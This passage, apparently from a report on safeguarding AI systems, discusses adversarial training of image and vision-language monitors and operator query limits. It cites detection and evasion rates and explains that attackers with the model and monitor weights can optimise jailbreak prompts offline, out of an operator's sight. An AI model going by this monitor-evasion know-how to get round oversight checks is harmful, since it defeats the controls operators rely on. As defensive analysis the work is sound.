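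Adversarial training is another way to strengthen a monitor, but training once on a fixed set of attacks did little to improve the image detectors of 2017. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time with 10 per cent more distortion. On small colour photographs, the same approach had to flag 40 per cent of normal images to catch 70 per cent of attacks, even when the attacker didn't know about it.

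The more successful form of adversarial training generates new attacks against each updated version of the network. Tramèr calls it the only empirical defence against adversarial examples to have "stood the test of time". It gave image classifiers about 79 per cent accuracy on small photographs with perturbations of 4/255, so it reduces successful attacks but doesn't eliminate them. SafeMLLM used this approach to train vision-language models themselves, rather than a monitor, to refuse harmful requests.

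### Limiting repeated attempts

An operator can also limit how many queries an account may send, or close accounts that trigger too many alarms. Neither measure slows an attacker who has copies of the model and the monitor. The attack on RTV needed 515 steps, but such an attacker would run them all on their own computer and send the operator only the finished prompt.

Query limits matter more when the weights are private, because the attacker then has to learn from the system's responses. A monitor that makes the search 13 times as long could make a black-box attack much easier to notice if the extra steps meant extra queries. Derya and Sunar counted optimisation steps for an attacker with full access, so an operator can't use their figure to decide how many queries to allow. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested a query limit. In Carlini and Wagner's image attacks, attackers without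 the detector's weights also prepared their images offline.
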